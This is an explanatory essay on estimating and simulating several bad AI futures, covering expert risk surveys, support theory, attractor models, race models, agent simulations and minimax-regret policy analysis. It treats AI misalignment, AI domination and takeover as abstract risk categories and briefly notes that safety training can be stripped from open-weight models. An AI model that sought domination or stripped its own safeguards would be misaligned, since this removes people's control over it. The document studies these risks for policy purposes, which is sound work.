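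The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5 per cent. For eleven specific scenarios, however, respondents rated how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. About 73 per cent thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 86 per cent said the same of false information such as deepfakes. These ratings can't go into a probability model, because people may be very concerned about something unlikely, or about something common that does limited harm.

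*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, helps explain the difficulty. Asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent named the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI, when slow harms such as inequality and fake news could accumulate. Another thought the most pressing risk was unethical companies. These two respondents could give the same overall probability while thinking of different futures.

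*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports probability estimates from the largest recent panel, made up of 272 experts from 37 countries. They took part in a three-round *Delphi study* between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the subject divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

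They did this once on the assumption that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The average chances of catastrophe for five of the risks were:

| Risk | Existing practices | Practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
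| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Of these five, the probability of power centralisation falls by the smallest proportion. One expert attributed this to the organisations developing AI often also being the best placed to capture its benefits. But "practical efforts" could mean different policies to different people, so the comparison is weak evidence of what any particular law would achieve.

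The 18 per cent isn't the probability of authoritarian capture either, because a $100 billion loss from an unfair distribution of benefits would count as a catastrophe under the same heading. The list of 24 risks puts surveillance in the same entry as disinformation and influence campaigns, and has no entry for stagnation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be comparable in severity to far more than one million deaths.

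There are also reasons to think the figures are too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and these experts rated only the risks in their own fields. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it caused 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

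The probabilities of the 24 risks can't be added together to give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and several catastrophes could happen in the same five years. An AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least 10 per cent and the other six at least 5, so the total would be at least 210 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't assess the chance of at least one catastrophe. For the five most severe risks alone, the reported figures are compatible with anything from 21.5 per cent, if the catastrophes always coincide, to 90 per cent, if they never do.

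### Why a longer list makes disaster look more likely

Even when outcomes don't overlap, people tend to give them a higher total probability when more of them are listed separately. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with *support theory*. They proposed that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself, and that a more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind.

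In one of their experiments, the students' average estimate of the share of deaths in the United States due to natural causes was 58 per cent. When other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages added up to 73 per cent, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

Support theory puts this in a simple formula. If *s* is the strength of the evidence a description brings to mind, the judged probability of A as against B is:

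s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a reader's evidence for "a bad AI future" has a strength of 2 and their evidence for "no bad AI future" has a strength of 8. The reader will put the chance of a bad future at 2/10, or 20 per cent. Now suppose the first phrase is "loss of control, authoritarian capture or stagnation" instead, and the three pathways bring to mind evidence of strength 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The total strength is now 3, so the answer rises to 3/11, or 27 per cent, even though the reader has learned nothing new about the world.

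This is a particular problem for models with several bad futures, which will tend to look more alarming than models with one, whatever the facts are. Uneven detail also distorts the comparison between outcomes. If a survey lists a coup and a slow capture separately but has only one entry for loss of control, respondents will probably assign too much probability to capture as a whole.

One correction is to ask people for the total first and then have them divide it. The 2023 model worked this way, so adding another type of catastrophe would have taken probability from the other types without raising the 26 per cent total. Where an analyst already has separate estimates, rescaling has a similar effect. Suppose experts put the chance of any bad outcome at 20 per cent, but their separate estimates, including one for "something else", add up to 35 per cent. Multiplying each estimate by 20/35 makes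 them consistent with the total. A 10 per cent estimate for loss of control becomes 5.7 per cent, and an 8 per cent estimate for capture becomes 4.6 per cent. This works only for outcomes that exclude one another, so rescaling the estimates for the 24 overlapping risks in the Delphi study would produce numbers with no clear meaning.

A shorter question doesn't always get a more accurate answer, though. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. When they removed major branches, people should have moved all the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. A short list of AI dangers can likewise make people's estimate of the total probability too low. An expert who had never thought of a government nationalising the AI companies has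 a good reason to raise their estimate after reading about it.

An analyst can measure how much listing the outcomes changes the estimates by dividing the experts at random. Half give a single probability for any bad outcome, and the other half give one for each outcome and for the residual class. Everyone then sees both sets of answers, with the reasons, and estimates the total again. If the groups still differ, say at 20 and 30 per cent, the analyst should publish both figures. An average with a decimal place would imply unjustified precision. *AI Futures*, a flawed simulation study, has the same fault when it gives its most probable scenario a chance of 11.6 per cent.

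## Simulating how societies reach different bad states

The competing-risks calculation kept each yearly rate the same regardless of earlier events. A dynamic simulation can drop that assumption. It repeatedly applies a set of rules to calculate next year's state of the world from this year's. The chance of a coup can then depend on how many officials AI has replaced, and the pace of replacement can depend on how the last crisis ended. Two societies that follow the same rules may end up in very different states because they started differently or because a shock hit one of them earlier.

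### Attractors, basins and traps

Suppose a country's oversight of AI has a score between 0 and 100. Oversight attracts money and skilled staff when the score is above 40 and loses them when it is below, so the score's distance from 40 grows by a tenth each year until the score reaches 0 or 100. With these invented numbers, a country that starts at 45 reaches 100 after 27 years, while one that starts at 35 reaches 0 after 22.

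In this example, 0 and 100 are *attractors*, states that a system moves towards and returns to after a small disturbance. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead to it, so the basin of 0 is every score below 40. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses the same definition and adds that deploying a powerful AI system among many other actors can shift the whole system from one basin to another.

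Timing matters a lot near the boundary. If a scandal in the first year lowers the first country's score by 6 points, to 39, the score then slides to 0. If the same scandal happens fifteen years later, when the score has reached about 61, it does no lasting harm.

A large enough shock can push a system out of an attractor. An *absorbing state* is one that nothing in the model can end. If the simulation has no revolutions, elections or foreign interventions, a dictatorship is absorbing simply because the modeller gave it no exit. Readers who see a lock-in should check whether several forces in the model hold the bad state in place or the modeller just left out the ways to escape.

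The boundary between basins can also move. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models learners who can develop a skill or hand the work to AI. They end up either highly skilled and independent or unskilled and fully reliant on AI. When the AI improves, the boundary moves, so some learners who would have become skilled end up reliant. This is a small-scale version of gradual disempowerment, and it requires no change in the learners themselves.

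### Opposite failures with nearly the same score

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, treats people and AI systems somewhat like two species that can help or harm each other. The core equation, reduced here to one variable, is:

dx/dt = b − ax − νx³

Here x is some condition of society, b is outside support, and the last term stops x from growing forever. The parameter a is positive when restraints such as governance outweigh the ways people and AI reinforce each other, and negative when they don't. With b = 0 and ν = 1, x goes to 0 from any starting point if a = 1. If a = −1, x goes to 1 when it starts above zero and to −1 when it starts below.

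Chakraborty proves that when the full model's equivalent of *a* is positive, society reaches the same end state from every starting point. Separate bad futures can't exist in that case, and the paper explores the other case by simulation. In the formal model, society also always moves in the direction that most improves an overall coexistence score, so a bad future can only be a low peak in that score where society gets stuck. Modelling rulers who make things worse for everyone else because they gain by it would require different rules.

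The simulation tracks four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Chakraborty compares three settings:

| Measure | No governance | Moderate governance | Excessive governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence index | 0.320 | 0.991 | 0.352 |
| Domination index | 0.452 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Conflict | 0.374 | 0.060 | 0.207 |
| Recovery time | 41.4 | 23.2 | 67.8 |

The coexistence index is high only when people, AI and governance are all doing well and conflict is low. It therefore falls when there is no governance and AI gains at people's expense. It also falls when excessive governance keeps AI development low, even though nobody dominates in that case. These two failures call for opposite remedies, but their scores on the index differ by only 0.032.

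The coexistence index can even rank the bad states in an order that many people would reject. Chakraborty also ran the model from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and initial governance. Of these, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to AI domination and 7.0 per cent to a stuck state with little benefit. The domination runs averaged 0.513 on the index, well above the 0.352 for excessive governance. Someone who chose policies by the index alone would therefore prefer AI domination to overregulation. That preference could be defended, but it is a value judgement that here results from a formula.

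The percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on the grid of starting values. The initial level of AI development largely determines which outcome a run reaches, so extending the grid to higher levels would probably have led more runs to end in domination.

Chakraborty then applied shocks to each setting. With moderate governance, society recovered within 4.0 to 7.4 time units. With no governance, it also recovered quickly, but to the same bad state. Quick recovery is undesirable in that case because people's efforts to escape the bad state won't last. The overgoverned society needed 85 time units to recover from a shock to governance.

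This model can produce only some of the five bad outcomes. Domination here means that AI has an advantage over people in general, so the model has no surveillance and no human rulers who could use AI to capture a state. Excessive governance only partly resembles stagnation, because it holds back AI specifically. Chakraborty presents the runs as tests of the theory's internal consistency, not as measurements of real societies.

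### Can beliefs freeze?

The pathway to frozen beliefs had no measurable threshold until *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) derived one for an idealised case. In this case, a single AI advises a group of people who are all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps making observations, tells the AI what they believe, and hears the AI's combined view in return. They treat that view as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count their opinion twice. The AI then learns from their exaggerated confidence.

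The threshold is:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. Everybody eventually finds the truth below the threshold, but above it the chance that they do is zero, even though they never stop making new observations.

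The left-hand side is the factor that multiplies an old opinion's weight each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. At 0.9, an opinion keeps about 0.5 per cent of its original weight after 50 trips. If the factor is 1.1, the weight grows to 117 times the original over the same number of trips, and the old opinion outweighs new evidence.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough for lock-in. An AI with millions of users wouldn't necessarily cause it, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues note. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 among its users, their number cancels out, and beliefs freeze only if people trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem shows only that beliefs won't settle on the exact truth, not how far off they will be, so even a tiny error counts as a false belief.

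In a second test, Qiu and colleagues replaced the equations with language models. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, simulated 100 people with opinions on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also simulated an authority that read everyone's opinions and sent back a combined statement. After 200 rounds, opinions on all four questions tested had converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this held across eight runs.

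Some convergence was almost certain, because the simulated people had instructions about how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence from outside. The move to the extremes is more surprising, because simple averaging would have left an evenly divided group near the middle. Real people who consult an AI might also move to the extremes, or the result might be a quirk of the model that simulated every role.

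The third test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, mainly those about morality, politics and religion. Variety in these subjects fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downward at each of three dates when the website switched to a newer version. This fits a loop in which new versions repeat users' earlier views to them, but something else could have changed on those dates. A stricter analysis followed the most active users individually. All six of its measures pointed to a loss of variety, though only two were statistically significant.

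This is weak evidence about beliefs because it covers what people mention to a chatbot. Someone might ask less about religion after changing their mind about it. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and propose randomised experiments.

Their formal model also leaves out fact-checking and other outside correction of the AI. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) includes some of this correction. If people depend on AI only moderately and somebody keeps correcting the data, its model settles into an acceptable state with little long-term growth. If dependence passes a critical level and correction is too weak, the model falls into a stable state with little diversity. A frozen-beliefs scenario should therefore specify who still corrects the AI and what evidence they use.

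### Why Big Brother keeps collapsing

In *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu constructed ten futures for human civilisation 1,000 years from now, to help astronomers think about what alien technology might look like. They started with 5,760 combinations of economic, political, social and technological conditions, removed the inconsistent ones and merged similar ones. They did not assign likelihoods to the futures. In the one called "Big Brother is Watching", an autocrat rations scarce resources on a heavily monitored Earth.

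Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated each of the ten futures 200 times. In the simulation, technology grows and resources shrink by fixed amounts each year. Civilisation collapses when resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses some of its technology, lies dormant for a number of years, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

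| Future | Initial resources | Used per year | Dormant years | Resources recovered | Yearly disaster risk | Average collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | 400 | 1.2 | 40 | 15% | 0.3% | Almost 10 |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 6.6 |
| Sword of Damocles | 1,600 | 1.0 | 50 | 25% | 0.5% | About 4.5 |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 0 | About 2 |
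| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Simple arithmetic gives most of Big Brother's result. Its 400 units of resources last 333 years. After each collapse it lies dormant for 40 years and restarts with 60 units, which last 50 years, so later collapses come 90 years apart. That makes eight collapses in 1,000 years, and random disasters raise the total to about ten. If Big Brother recovered 35 per cent of its resources each time, as Ouroboros does, it would collapse only five times, not counting disasters.

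None of these settings comes from evidence about dictatorships, and Blanco and colleagues say that the recovery values aren't based on observation. They assume that a society ruled by one person recovers 10 to 20 per cent of its resources, and the collapses result from that assumption and the assumed scarcity. The model contains no police, surveillance or revolts. The same settings return after each collapse, so the number of collapses doesn't show whether the ruler survived.

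Other results also depend heavily on the settings. Golden Age can't collapse, because it uses no resources and faces no disasters. Living with the Land is supposed to be a low-impact subsistence society, yet it has the highest rate of resource use of all ten futures. It is active only 38 per cent of the time, largely because of that high rate and its long recoveries.

The choice of futures limited what the simulation could find. The 2024 consistency check retained one-person rule only in a hierarchical society with scarce resources, and the final set combines it only with 2024-level technology. The simulation therefore never included a rich dictatorship run by advanced AI, which is what people who worry about AI-enabled coups have in mind. In the original set, Big Brother was still growing by 0.12 per cent a year at the end of the 1,000 years, and its repeated collapses first appeared with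 the 2026 settings.

Running each future 200 times doesn't remove this problem. Blanco and colleagues varied most settings by about 5 per cent, which shows the effect of small errors but not what would happen if a dictatorship recovered half of its resources. Their separate sensitivity analysis is more useful because it varies one setting at a time over a wide range, including recovery from 10 to 80 per cent. Resource use and recovery mattered most in nearly all the futures that collapsed, but in Sword of Damocles the disaster rate mattered most. In several places, a small change in a setting moved a future from mostly dormant to mostly active.

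The model also gives technology no influence on resources or disasters, so an advanced civilisation can't overcome scarcity through invention or be destroyed by something it builds. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge the first limit and suggest adding the missing feedback, but the second matters at least as much for AI futures.

### Races with one bad ending

Models of an AI race usually have a single bad ending. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. If a team has a capability of 0.8 and a rival with a capability of 0.6 takes no care, the team must keep its own care below 0.2 to win, which leaves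 a chance of disaster above 80 per cent. More teams and more hostility between them generally increase the danger, and so can knowing how capable the rivals are.

In later evolutionary-game models, including those of The Anh Han and colleagues, developers copy whichever strategy has been working well, whether safe or unsafe. These models can show how carelessness spreads through an industry even if nobody plans it.

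A more recent race model, in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), sets AI capability against society's stock of preventive measures. In one of the model's two basins, prevention stays ahead and the hazard shrinks towards zero. In the other, prevention runs out in finite time and the hazard then grows without limit.

These models are good for studying why competitors cut corners. But a winner with safe AI counts as a success, whatever the winner does with it. If s is the chance that the AI is safe and c is the chance that a winner with safe AI uses it to seize lasting power, the total chance of a bad ending is:

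(1 − s) + s × c

As in the earlier merger example, having fewer teams might raise s from, say, 80 to 90 per cent, but also raise c from 5 to 20 per cent. In the original race model, the danger would halve from 20 to 10 per cent. With capture included, it rises from 24 to 28 per cent. Safer AI gives the second term more weight, because someone who wants to rule with AI needs it to obey.

### Simulations with language-model agents

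A model with four variables cannot represent a general who hesitates or an official who leaks a memo. Some researchers therefore have language models play people and institutions, which exchange messages and choose actions in ordinary language. Researchers can represent politics much more easily this way, but they have much more difficulty telling whether the results mean anything.

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review by Larooij and Törnberg, found that researchers in this field rarely deal adequately with validation (checking a simulation against reality). Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make the old difficulties worse, because it is hard to see why an agent acted as it did. According to Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, 15 of the 35 studies in the review relied on plausibility alone. Plausible dialogue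 is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, because language models are trained to write plausible text.

Le and colleagues tested such simulations against the public record of AI policies. One task was to predict whether a policy would help or harm each group it affected. A single model that considered all the groups together scored 0.77, where 1 is perfect. A more lifelike simulation, in which a separate agent played each group, was less accurate without additional training. It scored 0.65, and three rounds of messages between the agents raised this only to 0.70. Additional training on real cases improved the agents' predictions.

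The agents' instructions also had a large effect. In one set of runs, the agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. When Le and colleagues told the agents to seek partners from the other country, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. One line of the instructions might therefore determine the result of a study of whether the two countries could agree to limit AI.

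*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports another criticism, that the agents tend to drift towards an "average persona". This is a serious problem for research on dystopias, because a coup may depend on a few unusually ruthless officers, and resistance to it on a few unusually stubborn judges. If every agent is reasonable and moderate, the simulation will probably produce too few coups and too little resistance to them.

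*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes a stricter test from older simulation research, which requires a model to reproduce several observed patterns at once. The Chinese facial recognition data could be used to test a simulated surveillance state this way. The simulation would have to match both the timing of police purchases and their effect on protests. Many sets of rules could produce one of these patterns by luck, but far fewer would produce both.

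### Reporting the results

A simulation with several bad endings should report each one separately, so the coexistence model should show domination, suppressed AI development and conflict side by side. Modellers who also want an overall index can publish its formula and show whether weighting the failures differently changes the ranking of policies.

Sensitivity runs should cover the range over which informed people disagree, which is usually much wider than 5 per cent. The most useful figure is often the value at which the outcome changes, such as the level of trust at which beliefs stop changing. Modellers should also vary the rules, for example by adding a revolt that can end a dictatorship. With language-model agents, they can reword the instructions and swap one model for another. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for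 robustness checks on such simulations.

The results should also be stated with their conditions. The finding that dictatorships collapse ten times in 1,000 years depends on the numbers assumed in the model. A state with 400 units of resources, which uses 1.2 a year and recovers 15 per cent after a 40-year collapse, will collapse eight times even without disasters. Likewise, AI domination followed from 40.5 per cent of the starting points that Chakraborty tried. Making a forecast from that figure would require locating the present world on the grid, and the model's variables don't yet have real-world measures.

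## Testing policies against several bad futures

A simulation can show where a society might end up, but a government has to choose a policy without knowing which danger it faces. The government can compare how each policy would do in each kind of future and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them. Which policy it finds depends heavily on which futures the analysts include.

### Three policies and three dangers

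Suppose a government is choosing between one central AI project, wide distribution of AI among many companies and countries, and strict restriction of AI development. It considers three kinds of world, and it can't choose which one it is in. In the first, AI is very hard to align, so the main danger is loss of control. In the second, alignment is manageable but ambitious leaders are ready to use AI against their opponents, so the main danger is authoritarian capture. In the third, institutions easily get stuck, so the main danger is stagnation.

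These invented figures show how much harm would occur under each policy, from 0 (none) to 10:

| Loss | Loss of control | Capture | Stagnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central project | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Wide distribution | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Strict restriction | 2 | 6 | 9 |

An analyst who models only loss of control will recommend restriction, which has the lowest loss in that column.

Once there are more columns, no policy is best in all of them, so the government needs a rule for choosing. One common rule uses *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy for that future. The central project's regret under capture, for example, is 9 − 3 = 6. The *minimax regret* rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Economists have used it where experts disagree about the basic facts. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025)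 cites a study that applied it to climate policy under a range of assumptions about how strongly the climate responds to emissions and how much damage warming does.

| Regret | Loss of control | Capture | Stagnation | Largest without capture | Largest of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central project | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Wide distribution | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Strict restriction | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

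If the analyst considers stagnation as well as loss of control, the central project is the best choice, with a largest regret of 2. If the analyst also adds capture, distribution is best, with a largest regret of 5. The recommendation changes each time the list of dangers grows, even though the losses stay the same.

The result would reverse if courts and a legislature could restrain the central project well enough to lower its loss under capture from 9 to 7. Its largest regret would then fall to 4, and it would win again. At a loss of 8, it would tie with distribution. The government would therefore learn more from studying those restraints than from refining the rest of the table.

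The result also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose a total worldwide ban is added, with losses of 0, 10 and 10. Its largest regret is 8, so it isn't chosen. But it lowers the best possible loss under loss of control from 2 to 0. This raises distribution's largest regret to 7, so the central project is chosen instead, with a largest regret of 6. It seems odd that a rejected option can change the choice between the others. Analysts who use minimax regret should check whether adding or removing options changes their answer.

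A simpler rule is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Distribution is also the best policy under this rule, with a worst-case loss of 7. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* argues that this rule is often too conservative, since it ignores a policy's results in every future except its worst.

A government willing to use rough probabilities can compare average losses. If it thinks capture and stagnation are equally likely, distribution has the lowest average when the chance of loss of control is below 50 per cent, and restriction has the lowest above that. At exactly 50 per cent, all three policies average 4.75. The central project has the single lowest average only if stagnation is more likely than capture. Two officials who put the chance of loss of control at 10 and 40 per cent could therefore agree on distribution, as long as both think capture and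 stagnation are equally likely.

These are the probabilities of each kind of world, and the policy affects only what happens within each one. Preventing one bad outcome can make another more likely, so each loss should include the policy's later effects.

### One AI project or several

The first two rows of the table reflect a dispute over the benefits of a single project. It would end the race between Western companies and have fewer security systems to protect, and it could use the government's best defences against theft. Forethought accepts these points but doubts the benefits would be large. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American models. Regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them, and competitors also have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

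Forethought's main concern is power, because a single project would have no rival with the expertise to expose wrongdoing or detect a secret loyalty. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems to the public. The project's designers could let other companies adapt and sell its models, and forbid the project to lobby or buy political advertising. But a powerful project could ignore such rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Someone who thinks the project would follow the rules has a reason to enter 7 instead of 9 in the capture column.

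*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case for worrying about a single project, concedes that many developers might find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Several projects may also protect people less than it seems. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up AI progress. If this happens fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happens to the rest of the world, including whether to give any power back. Starting with five projects would then help only if the others stayed close behind the leader.

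Who governs the central project also matters. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls a project shared between countries the most desirable feasible option, but raises the concern that it might be more bureaucratic and concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

A 2023 essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center describes two routes to dystopia. Companies and authoritarian states could control powerful AI without accountability, or unrestricted public access to it could cause irreversible harm. The essay recommends investing in democratic institutions that could decide, across borders if necessary, what to centralise. It puts the chance of a dystopian 2040 above 95 per cent without a great effort and as low as 10 per cent with one, but these figures are one person's guesses.

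### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument for much more surveillance. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons would have been a black ball if anyone could have made them at home from common materials.

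The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If people keep inventing, they may eventually draw a black ball, and they can't put it back.
2. Some people would use it, out of hatred, ideology or greed.
3. Ordinary policing can't stop all of them, and countries don't cooperate reliably enough to fill the gaps.
4. Surviving a black ball that individuals can use would therefore require far more effective policing everywhere, probably with constant monitoring.

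Suppose an AI model lets anyone create a deadly pandemic, and one person in ten million wants to. In a world of eight billion people, that is 800 people. If the police stop 99 per cent of them, eight remain, and one may be enough. Even a very good police force would fail in such a world, so the argument leads to nearly complete surveillance.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know that such a technology exists, and he recognises that the surveillance could help a tyrant. Critics can object that some defences don't require watching everyone. Vaccines and better air filters would make a pandemic less deadly, and laboratories that sell DNA could screen their orders. These measures work best against attacks that need rare materials or equipment. Bostrom's argument is much harder to answer if an attack needs only a laptop and kitchen supplies.

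Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two opposite dangers. In "21st Century Visigoths", AI gives so many people persuasion tools, cyberweapons and biological weapons that terrorism becomes almost continuous. In "Freedom in Security", Western countries form an alliance in 2035 to protect the world from rogue AI and mass-casualty attacks. Nobody sets out to create a dictatorship, but fear of these attacks leads the alliance to build a temporary surveillance system that becomes permanent, and the persuasion tools it built to counter propaganda start to distort its own decisions.

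Martin gives rogue actors and this kind of surveillance creep as an example of risks that seem to call for contradictory remedies. The report rates a global totalitarian state as fairly implausible and expresses more concern about war and the spread of weapons. That might seem to favour surveillance, but the ratings rest on intuition, and the report rates a mild increase in authoritarianism as more plausible than the full dystopia.

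A government could avoid part of the conflict by monitoring dangerous materials and very large computing facilities instead of people. It could also give the monitoring law an expiry date and let an independent court review how officials use the data. These measures would not satisfy someone who expects a black ball that needs only a laptop, but they would keep a response to lesser dangers from becoming a surveillance state.

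### Open weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on LessWrong, notes that users can easily remove the safety training from an open-weight model. Martin advises against releasing dangerous models openly because terrorists and hackers could use them. A developer can release a withheld model later but can't recall weights that others have copied.

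Open weights let small companies, universities and poorer countries use AI without a large supplier's permission. Outsiders can inspect the models, and a government can't cut off its critics' access by pressuring one company. Sarma and colleagues warn that barriers to open development could concentrate power in a few laboratories, and that badly designed rules could hold back defensive uses of AI.

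Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a given model. A model that finds software flaws might help defenders most if a delayed release gives them six months to repair their systems before criminals get it. Six months would probably be far too short for a model that makes biological weapons easy to produce.

The earlier table omits mass-casualty misuse. If we add it as a fourth column, with losses of 3 for the central project, 9 for distribution and 2 for restriction, distribution's largest regret rises to 7, while the central project's stays at 6. The central project is therefore the better choice again, as it was before capture was added. A government that models three bad futures could still choose a bad policy if it leaves out a fourth that is serious enough.

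### A pause

People usually defend a pause as protection against loss of control, but it might also help with other dangers. Forethought argues that a race makes it harder to counter AI takeover, coups and the spread of dangerous technology, because that work takes time and investment.

The first argument against the pause is that delay would mean lost innovation. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can count the innovations researchers never pursued, so governments may give this loss too little weight. Countries that ignored the pause could also overtake those that observed it, and enforcing it might create the kind of self-sustaining ban described earlier.

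These objections apply much more to an indefinite pause than to one with a credible end date. In the original table with three dangers, restriction has a loss of 9 under stagnation. If a credible end date lowered this to 6, restriction's largest regret would drop to 4, the lowest of any policy. At 7 it would tie with distribution. Supporters and opponents of "a pause" may have different policies in mind, so an analyst should test each version separately.

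### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is a way to choose policies under deep uncertainty. Analysts start with the policies people are considering and run each one through many plausible futures. They then look for the conditions in which it fails, revise it and test it again.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, contrasts testing policies against several futures with "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials agree on a forecast and then choose the best policy for it. Predict-then-act planning can fail if officials never agree on a forecast, or if they agree on one that turns out to be wrong. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that using several models and involving the public in the analysis could restore communication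 that has broken down between experts, decision-makers and citizens.

An early application compared four climate policies: doing nothing, taxing carbon, subsidising clean technology, and combining the tax and subsidy. The researchers generated 1,611 futures that all matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in their emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century. The combination did well by minimax regret, and also by the less cautious criterion of low regret in as many futures as possible.

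The second test can mislead when there are several kinds of bad future. If 900 of 1,000 runs are variations on loss of control and 100 are about capture, a policy can have low regret in 90 per cent of the runs and still lead to dictatorship in every run where capture was the main danger. Counting runs this way gives loss of control nine times the weight of capture, which the analyst may not have intended. Reporting the share of acceptable runs separately for each danger is safer.

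The same runs can show which policies fail together. For example, a policy that relies on voluntary outside audits and one that relies on rivals exposing each other might both fail in scenarios where companies merge. A government that adopted both would have less protection than it thought.

### Finding the futures in which a policy fails

*Scenario discovery* searches thousands of runs for a short description of the conditions under which a policy misses its goals, so that the failures can be explained to people who won't read every run. It starts from the failures, whereas most scenario writers start from the drivers.

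The usual algorithm starts with a box that contains every run. At each step, it tests cutting a small slice from either end of each driver's range, such as the runs in which the leading AI company is furthest ahead. It then makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box. The limits of the final box define a scenario, such as "AI is hard to align and a rival is less than six months behind".

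Analysts judge the box by its *density*, the share of runs inside it that are failures, and its *coverage*, the share of all failures that are inside it. They also want few limits to define the box, so that people can understand it. These three aims conflict. Slides hosted by Cambridge Judge Business School (2020), which cite Bryant and Lempert's 2010 work on the method, describe an algorithm that offers many alternative boxes for the user to weigh against each other.

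*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench software that follows Bryant and Lempert's settings, gives an example. Of its 882 runs, 89 are cases of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100 per cent. But its coverage is only 51 per cent, and it limits six drivers, which would make a fairly complicated scenario. To include the other 44 cases, the analyst can loosen the limits and accept some irrelevant runs, or search for a second box.

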